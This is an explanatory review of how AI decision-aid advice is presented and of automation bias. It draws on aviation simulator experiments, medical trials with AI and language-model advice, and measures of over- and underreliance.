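# How AI decision advice is presented: options, ranking, probabilities and automation bias

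## Decision aids, automation bias and how reliance is measured

A decision aid gives a person information or advice for a decision the person still makes. Examples are a ward monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's oxygen level falls and a program that analyses a scan and names the most likely disease. Researchers in aviation, medicine and human–computer interaction were studying decision aids well before machine learning supplied the advice. Much of their work concerns how results are presented. The same result can be shown as evidence alone, a single recommendation, several options, or a list with a ranking or probabilities, and the form can affect what people decide.

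Decision aids have two functions, alerting and recommending. An alerting aid draws attention to an event that the user might otherwise miss. It is silent most of the time, and users may come to treat the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. A recommending aid supplies an answer to a question the user already faces, such as which drug to give. Many systems do both. For example, a cockpit computer may display one message that reports an engine fire and advises the pilot to shut the engine down.

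### Levels and stages of automation

The usual terms for how much of a decision a machine takes over come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles that proposed a ten-level scale. At level one the person works without help. At level two the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it suggests one. The higher levels concern who acts. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time, and at level ten it acts without consulting anyone.

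Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the scale and divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. A monitor that collects a patient's readings and plots their trend automates acquisition and analysis, but not the choice of treatment. A program that lists possible treatments automates selection at a low level, and one that names a single treatment automates it at a higher level.

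The scale is incomplete for display design because its lower levels depend on how many alternatives remain, not on their order or any figures printed beside them. A complete list of diagnoses with the most likely at the top is therefore level two, but a hurried doctor may read only the top line and so use it as level four.

### Automation bias and Skitka's experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads people to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or fail to act because the system gave no prompt (an omission error). Authors often conflate it with the related idea of complacency, which means checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works. Complacency describes how a person monitors the system, whereas automation bias also covers how the person uses its advice when deciding.

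*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe outcomes, so overreliance does not prove automation bias. For example, a radiologist may study an image carefully, reach the wrong conclusion unaided, and then find that the software has made the same mistake.

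The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in a 1996 book chapter, drawing on work with cockpit automation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center, presents experiments that measured it. In the main study, 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty directives, but said the map and gauges were always accurate.

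Across 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that required a response and gave a wrong directive on six others. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for participants without it. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but her means imply 59%.) Aided participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though the instruments contradicted them and participants knew the instruments were perfectly reliable. One participant resisted all six wrong directives, and 23.1% followed every one.

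Participants guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%, so overestimating its reliability does not explain the new mistakes it led them to make. Despite those mistakes, the aided group scored higher overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the research, describes a simulated flight in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, but afterwards wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

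Skitka then tested remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. In training, some were told that they could check the directives, some that they must, and some that they must and were also taught about omission and commission errors. Neither a second crew member nor the on-screen reminder made a difference, and none of the remedies reduced omissions. Teaching students about the errors did reduce commission errors. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could.

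Skitka's last three studies are the most relevant to how advice is displayed. A person who obeys a wrong directive may have ignored the gauges, or may have read them and trusted the computer more. To tell which, Skitka wrote scenarios in which the computer and the gauges contradicted each other. Participants saw both, along with the reliability of each as a percentage. In the aircraft scenario, the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. Seventy students made 18 choices each, scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The mean score was 0.01. It was −0.01 in a car scenario and 0.04 in a nuclear plant scenario. When people could see both sources, they showed no general preference for the computer, and in the aircraft scenario they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

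Skitka concluded that commission errors arise mainly because people stop looking for more information once they have a directive. If she is right, showing contrary evidence beside the advice should help more than warning people to be careful. But the scenarios were easier than real use, because participants weren't flying an aircraft at the same time and were told the reliability of every source for each decision, which real systems seldom do. Participants also showed a separate bias towards action in the car and power plant scenarios, where one source recommended acting and the other recommended not acting. This bias was stronger when action looked safe or inaction looked dangerous.

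### From reliance to accuracy

Skitka's aided group made more of one kind of error and still scored higher, which a simple formula makes less puzzling. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *r* the user's accuracy on cases where the aid is right, and *s* the user's accuracy on cases where the aid is wrong. Then

final accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*s*

In Skitka's main study, the aid behaved correctly on 88 of the 100 events, so *a* = 0.88. Aided participants responded correctly to 83.03 of those 88, so *r* is about 0.944. They got 5.64 of the other 12 right, so *s* is 0.47. The formula gives 0.887, which matches the group's actual score. Unaided participants got 71.85 of the 88 right and, by subtraction, nearly all of the 12, though they had no false directives to follow. With the aid, participants therefore got about eleven more of the 88 right but about six fewer of the 12.

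An aid can also make its user less accurate. In an invented example, a user is right 80% of the time unaided, with *r* = 0.92 and *s* = 0.35. With an aid that is 85% accurate, the user's accuracy is 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.35, or about 83%, a gain of three points. With an aid that is 70% accurate, it is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.35, or about 75%, which is worse than the user would have done alone. The break-even point is an aid accuracy of about 79%.

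Even with the gain, performance fell short of the 0.85 that the better aid would have scored alone. Such shortfalls are common. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which human–AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

A display can change *r* and *s* separately. If a new layout for the weaker aid helps users catch its errors and raises *s* from 0.35 to 0.60, final accuracy rises to about 0.82, above the unaided level. If the same layout also makes users doubt good advice, so that *r* drops to 0.85, accuracy is only about 0.78, which is below the unaided level again. An experiment that reports only a fall in overreliance therefore leaves out whether users also rejected more good advice.

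The values of *r* and *s* are specific to particular users and a particular aid, and people who notice that an aid has become less accurate may rely on it less. The cases an aid gets wrong may also be hard for everyone. If unaided users would score only 0.50 on those cases, an *s* of 0.35 should be compared with 0.50 rather than the overall figure of 0.80, which means the advice lowered their score by 15 percentage points. Measuring the harm requires a group that judges the same cases without advice, as Skitka's unaided students did for omissions.

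### Why agreement is a poor measure

How often people agree with a decision aid is the easiest thing to record about its use. Agreement is different from decision quality, which is how good the final decision is against a reference standard, such as a biopsy or the judgement of an expert panel. The three hypothetical groups of users below illustrate the difference, using an AI that is right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

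| Users | Right when the AI is right (*r*) | Right when the AI is wrong (*s*) | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 75% |
| Follow most | 0.90 | 0.30 | 85% | 75% |
| Question many | 0.80 | 0.60 | 70% | 75% |

Agreement with the AI ranges from 70% to 100% across the groups, while accuracy is the same. Neither measure is enough on its own to assess reliance. Accuracy does not show that the group with the lowest agreement catches most of the AI's errors, while the group with the highest agreement catches none.

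*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that overreliance rose when recommendations came with the outcome the model predicted. With those predictions shown, participants overrode only 29.1% of the wrong recommendations. Final accuracy was similar in the three conditions (65.9%, 65.5% and 66.9%), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase in overreliance.

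The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows that a display can make people agree with AI advice more often without good reason. Its 240 participants judged prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications, and some also saw the verdict that each source supported on its own. Participants followed the combined advice more often when the two verdicts matched. The cases were chosen so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched, so a match was no evidence that the advice was correct. Participants became more willing to follow the advice but no better at telling when it was wrong. For similar reasons, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scores alignment with the advice separately from the quality of the treatment.

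Raw agreement is also flawed because it includes every case in which the user would have given the same answer without the advice, as Raees and Papangelis point out. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use the first answer. The switch fraction is how often people change that answer to adopt the advice. The weight of advice, which suits numerical estimates, is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who values a car at €10,000, sees a recommendation of €14,000 and settles on €13,000 has a weight of 0.75.

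Reliance can be measured only when the person and the AI initially disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines it as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. But a person who switches often may be sensible or gullible, depending on how good the advice is, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements by whether the user or the AI was right. When the user's first answer is correct and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is correct, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the answer is underreliance.

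Suppose a doctor's first answer differs from the AI's in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them and the doctor in the other 10. The doctor switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 and in 6 of the 10. The switch fraction is 21 out of 30, or 70%, but a doctor who is good at judging when to switch and one who is bad at it could both have that fraction. Separating the cases by who was right shows that this doctor switches in 75% of the cases where the AI is right, but keeps the original answer in only 40% of the cases where the doctor is right. Experimenters call the first share relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance.

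Such figures come from people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and so had already done some of the thinking that automation bias cuts short. On a real ward, the advice may arrive together with the case. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the answer-first sequence at least in part, and 20 used novices, so the published rates may not apply to experts at work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to measure reliance without a first answer when separate groups work with and without AI. For each case, it treats the share of the unaided group who disagree with the AI as the largest possible shift towards the AI's advice, and compares this with how far the advised group's decisions actually shifted.

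None of these measures captures omission errors, because when an aid gives no advice, the user has nothing to accept or reject. Studies of alerting aids therefore still need to compare users with unaided people. In recent studies, the size of the bias varies a good deal with the task and the users.

### One case in four displays

In an invented case, a model reads a patient's record and assigns the values 0.46, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.04 to four possible diagnoses, A, B, C and D. The system could display this output to the doctor in any of the following ways.

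| Display | On the screen | Missing from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | A | B has almost the same value |
| Unordered set | B or A | Which of them has the higher value; C and D |
| Ranked list | 1. A, 2. B, 3. C, 4. D | The size of the gaps |
| List with probabilities | A 46%, B 41%, C 9%, D 4% | How often such figures prove right |

The formats use the same model calculation and differ only in the last step. A single recommendation shows the diagnosis with the highest probability. A set needs a rule for what to include, here a cut-off of 0.10; without one, all four diagnoses appear and the doctor learns little. A ranked list orders the diagnoses by probability but omits the values, so the gap between A and B (0.05) looks the same as the gap between B and C (0.32). Showing the probabilities as percentages preserves these differences, but the percentages can be read literally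 only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 46% of the diagnoses given a probability of 46% turn out to be correct.

If the model is calibrated, the single recommendation is right in 46% of such cases, while the set of A and B contains the right diagnosis in 87%. The doctor still has to do the hardest part of the work, choosing between A and B, even though the set looks like a far more accurate aid. In the formula, *a* rises, and *r* is likely to fall because a correct set no longer gives the doctor the answer. If all four diagnoses are listed and the patient has one of them, *a* is 1 and final accuracy depends entirely on how well the doctor chooses.

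What counts as agreement also depends on the display. A doctor who settles on B has rejected the single recommendation, followed the unordered set, or taken the second entry on the ranked list. An experiment that compared rates of agreement would therefore be measuring something different for each display, but it could compare accuracy across all four, because whether the patient has B doesn't depend on how the advice is shown.

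## How often people follow wrong advice, and why

Published figures for automation bias range from about 7% of decisions to a fall in accuracy of 60 percentage points. They vary partly because users and tasks differ, and partly because experimenters count the bias in different ways. Most of the recent experiments are medical.

### Recent experiments

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied a routine pathology task, estimating by eye the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. Laboratories need the estimate because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too little tumour. The 28 participants, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, first assessed 20 images without help. Two weeks later they assessed the same images alongside predictions from a working AI model. A ten-second countdown ran for half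 the images in each round.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one form of DNA sequencing. Rosbach and colleagues recorded automation bias when a participant had been right alone, saw a wrong prediction and then gave a wrong estimate, which happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In a smaller number, 29, participants corrected a wrong estimate after seeing a correct prediction. The average distance from the true percentage still shrank with AI, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The counts of switches exclude improvements that didn't cross the 25% threshold. No group judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two sittings.

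Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that marks sentences in a child's medical notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis by counting the criteria met. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two of them with the software. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong.

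That second figure is 4 decisions out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. Participants were right in 66.7% of decisions without the software, so they did no better with correct advice than with none. The study provides at most weak evidence of automation bias. Its most striking result concerns the trainees and is discussed below under expertise.

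The randomised evidence on language models is firmer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of erroneous advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically, and all could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the experimenters had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

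Doctors offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the flawed-advice group and 90.5% in the error-free group. If the reasoning score averages all six cases, and the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on its three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on each case that contained one. But the trial had no comparison group without access to AI, so some of the gap may reflect the missing benefit of good advice rather than doctors doing worse than they would have alone.

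An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how radiologists respond to suggested ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, though the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

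Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, some of the drop in accuracy would have occurred without AI.

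Missing advice can mislead readers too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also had fewer fixations and shorter gazes on these cases. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike Dratsch and colleagues' study, it also tested readers without AI. Its results match Skitka's finding that students with an aid overlooked events the aid did not flag.

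### Older reviews

In a systematic review, Goddard and colleagues (2012) proposed the strict count that Rosbach and colleagues used, which includes only cases where a person abandons a correct judgement after wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite the review for rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties, close to their own result. Most of those earlier studies concerned yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few involved images.

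Wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely, according to a pooled estimate that Rosbach and colleagues attribute to the systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017). If this is a relative increase, clinicians who would be wrong in 20% of cases on their own would be wrong in about 25% after wrong advice.

Some figures on how often people follow wrong advice come from outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly identified atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

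### Why the figures differ

The four main experiments measure different things.

| Experiment | Main result | Cases included | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% of estimates went from right to wrong | All assisted estimates | The same person's earlier estimate |
| Leroy and colleagues | 40.0% correct, against 62.5% | Cases with wrong advice | Cases with correct advice |
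| Qazi and colleagues | 73.3% score, against 84.9% | Six cases, three with wrong advice | Doctors given error-free advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 19.8% to 45.5% correct, against about 80% | Cases with wrong advice | Cases with correct advice |

Much of the difference between the pathology and mammography results comes from the choice of denominator. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. In the mammography study, suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, and accuracy on those cases was lower by 37 points for the most experienced readers and 60 points for the least experienced. Averaging that loss over all 40 cases gives a roughly comparable figure of 11 to 18 points, still about twice the pathology effect.

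The conversion also works the other way. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pathology model was wrong in 140 of the 560 estimates and that the experts had been right on their own in 100 of those 140. The 38 reversals would then be 38% of those 100 estimates.

Even within one experiment, the size of the bias depends on the measure. Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the participant's first estimate and the AI's prediction, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. By this measure, the experts gave the AI almost as much influence as their own judgement, although only 7% of estimates met the strict definition of automation bias. Most changes either improved the estimate or left it on the same side of 25%.

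Dratsch and colleagues also gave readers a reason to trust the system before it made any mistakes. The pathologists used a real model that was highly accurate on only about half of the images, and they did not see a run of correct predictions first. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first assessments. These differences are consistent with trust contributing to the larger effect in mammography, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that it did.

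How wrong the advice is also matters. If a pathologist moves from 24% to 26% after a slightly mistaken prediction, the change crosses the 25% threshold and counts as automation bias, while a far worse move from 60% to 30% doesn't count because both figures are above 25%. In the 38 recorded reversals, the final estimates missed the true value by an average of 23.6 points, so the reversals were not mostly trivial. In the language-model trial, every inserted error was designed to be clinically significant.

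Participants also had different ways to check the advice. The pathologists could zoom in on the tissue and see which cells the model had detected. The doctors in Pakistan could use conventional reference sources and had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Radiologists who doubted a BI-RADS suggestion could do little except look at the same mammogram again.

### Causes

Some of the effect may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. People who are unsure tend to take advice, and the conditions below make them more likely to take it without checking.

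Strong evidence from human-factors research links automation bias mainly to settings where people do several things at once. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, found that people using a flight simulator missed many failures of an automated monitor while they were also steering and managing fuel, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. Skitka's students, too, had several tasks at once. But the bias can occur without competing tasks. The radiologists and doctors in the recent experiments reviewed one case at a time and still made errors after wrong advice.

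**Effort of verification.** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to confirm. Sánchez hypothesizes that the same effect explains why AI helps clinicians find growths during a colonoscopy but did not improve their diagnostic reasoning in a trial of written cases. A doctor can check a mark on a screen by looking at the marked spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much work as making one. The trials did not test this explanation.

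Skitka's last studies also support this explanation. When the screen already showed the contrary evidence and how reliable it was, participants had no general preference for the computer. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether doctors did better with a guide to which recommendations deserved scrutiny. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

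These results are consistent, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The trial changed both what doctors knew about the advice and how much work it took to check, and few experiments vary the effort alone. Making the basis for a suggestion easy to see also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. The autism software underlined the sentences behind its suggestion, but the trainees in the study still gave a wrong answer in every case where the suggestion was wrong.

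**Time pressure.** The evidence is mixed. The pathologists reversed a correct estimate in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, the difference in error is only descriptive, and with 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, chance could easily have produced it.

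Their evidence that haste increases reliance is better. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it in full), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant increase. Of the other experiments they cite, one found more dependence on automation under time pressure and another found less. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a commentary by van Zyl (2026), cites reviews from 2025 as confirming that the bias is more common when people are short of time, which is too confident given the conflicting experiments. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

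People check an aid less when it has been reliable, probably because checking rarely finds an error. If the aid is wrong once in 20 cases, a user who checks every case will find nothing wrong in 19 of them. The simulator evidence for this lapse in checking is strong, though it concerns monitoring more than diagnosis. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught far fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low.

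The medical evidence is weaker because none of the four main experiments tested whether a record of correct advice made people check less. Clinicians may also trust an aid with a poor record. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a commercial sepsis model already used in hundreds of American hospitals. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were wrong. Staff who see alerts one patient at a time are unlikely to work out these rates themselves.

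People tend to handle a decision aid's first mistake worse than its later ones, because until then they have only seen it succeed. Human-factors researchers call this the first-failure effect and have reported it in simulator studies. Afterward, people may trust the aid so little that they reject good advice.

There is little clinical evidence on the first-failure effect. Dratsch and colleagues created suitable conditions for testing it by starting with ten correct suggestions, but the published averages combine the first wrong suggestion with the eleven that followed. Experiments with this many errors may understate the problem, because a radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has repeated chances to become suspicious. In practice, the first serious error could come after months of good advice. Sánchez warns that the high error rate makes the mammography figures a poor estimate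 of automation bias in routine screening. The first-failure effect is one reason radiologists could be more likely to follow any single error there, even if such errors are rarer.

**Expertise.** There is good evidence that experienced people follow advice less. In Rosbach and colleagues' model, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between people with under five years' experience and those with over 15. In a simulation with only 20 radiology residents, using written cases instead of images, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong protective effect of training level (odds ratio 0.09).

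It is less certain whether experts are better at telling good advice from bad. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did about as well as the others when the suggestion was right and much better when it was wrong, which suggests that they were better at telling the two apart. Even so, they gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. In the autism study, fully trained clinicians did better than trainees when the software was wrong (4 of 6 decisions right, against 0 of 4) but worse when it was correct (9 of 16, against 11 of 16). These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with trained clinicians being more sceptical of the software in general, which protects them against bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice.

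The doctors in Pakistan had completed a course in AI and were still misled, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

People's own skills may decline as they use AI. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in unaided colonoscopies was 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so changes in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

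### Rejecting good advice

Measures that make people more sceptical can also make them reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. Sánchez gives median scores of 76% for the doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

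Underreliance is one possible reason. The researchers suggested that doctors may have stuck to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. They also suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts. If so, the advice doctors got from GPT-4 may have been worse than the answers it gave when tested alone. The trial did not test either explanation.

Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, but the same person can show both, accepting a wrong answer that looks plausible and rejecting a correct one that looks odd.

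The average shortfall of human–AI combinations that Mishra and colleagues cite comes from an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). That analysis also found that combining people and AI improved results when the people were more accurate alone, but that adding a person lowered them when the AI was more accurate alone. Medical Economics also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

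The accuracy formula shows why a good aid is hard to improve on. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases and its users catch half of its errors, which is far better than most of the radiologists did. To match the aid's accuracy, the users must still be right in at least 94% of the cases where the aid is right. Even slightly below that rate, they introduce more errors than they catch.

People working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than people working without it. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings. They also had 44% less reading to do. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it doesn't show how many correct warnings the radiologists overruled.

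## Showing evidence or recommending an action, and when

A cockpit computer that detects ice on an aircraft can show the pilot where the ice is or what to do about it. Human-factors researchers call the first a status display and the second a command display. In the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, a status display automates the analysis of information, and a command display also automates the next stage, choosing what to do. A status display leaves the pilot more to do, but it also gives the pilot a moment to notice if the display doesn't match how the aircraft is handling.

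### Status and command displays

Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared showing evidence with recommending an action in a simulated air-defence task with 32 participants in four groups. One group had no aid, one saw status information about each target, one saw a recommendation, and one saw both. All three kinds of aid helped when they were correct. When the aid was wrong, performance fell least in the group that saw only status information.

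Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran a similar comparison with 27 pilots. Nine flew with no aid, nine with a status display and nine with a command display. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed either on the wing or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft. Wing icing and tailplane icing call for nearly opposite recoveries. The status display showed where the ice was, and the command display also recommended a response.

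Both displays improved the pilots' handling when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none. This was mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Performance suffered particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

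In a study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), 18 participants in a military simulation chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. One aid supplied only relevant information, while the other three recommended pairings. The lowest level of recommendation listed every possible pairing in order of priority, the middle level showed the best three, and the highest showed only the best one. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, all the aids improved performance when they were accurate, but wrong advice cut accuracy below what people achieved unaided, especially at the highest level.

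Researchers usually infer from these experiments that recommendations help more than descriptions when they are right and do more harm when they are wrong. If so, a command display raises *r* (the user's accuracy when the aid is right) and lowers *s* (the user's accuracy when it is wrong) in the accuracy formula, and the better display depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that users have *r* = 0.92 and *s* = 0.55 with a status display, and *r* = 0.98 and *s* = 0.30 with a command display. The command display then gives more correct decisions if the aid is right in more than about 81% of cases.

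That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error made after wrong advice does five times as much damage as an error made after good advice, the aid must be right in more than about 95% of cases for the command display to be the better choice. Sarter and Schroeder's caution therefore makes most sense where a wrong action is hard to undo, such as when an aircraft is close to the ground.

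### How firm the evidence is

The three experiments had 77 participants in total, so the inference needs support from other studies. Manzey's group in Berlin tested it, expecting to confirm it. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that could develop nine different faults. A quarter of the students diagnosed and managed the faults without an aid. The others had one of three aids. The first named the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third also carried out the actions once the student approved.

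The aids' first 18 diagnoses in the experiment were correct. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of these faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis, but students with the most automated aid took an average of 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, compared with about 28 seconds for students with the other two.

Then each aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault accepted the diagnosis (42.9%), as did seven of the 14 whose aid also recommended actions (50%) and five of the 14 whose aid would act for them (35.7%). Only one of the 14 unaided students got the same fault wrong. All the aids therefore misled some students, but there was no sign that the more automated ones misled more of them.

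This result is weak evidence against the usual inference. With 14 students in a group, the 14-point difference between the highest and lowest rates has a margin of error of roughly 36 points either way. The mistake was also in the diagnosis, which appeared on all three screens, so a student who accepted it had already gone wrong before acting on any recommendation. The experiment therefore tests whether a recommendation makes people less critical of the diagnosis behind it, not whether a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong description.

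The students' mouse clicks show that, of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Skitka had concluded that people follow wrong directives mainly because they stop looking for other information, but most of these students did look. Showing users contrary evidence therefore does not guarantee that they take it in.

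Results also vary widely between experiments that use the same kind of aid. In two earlier studies with a simulated life-support system, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people spent more time checking the diagnosis when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. But that aid gave them a fixed interval to object, so they had less reason to hurry.

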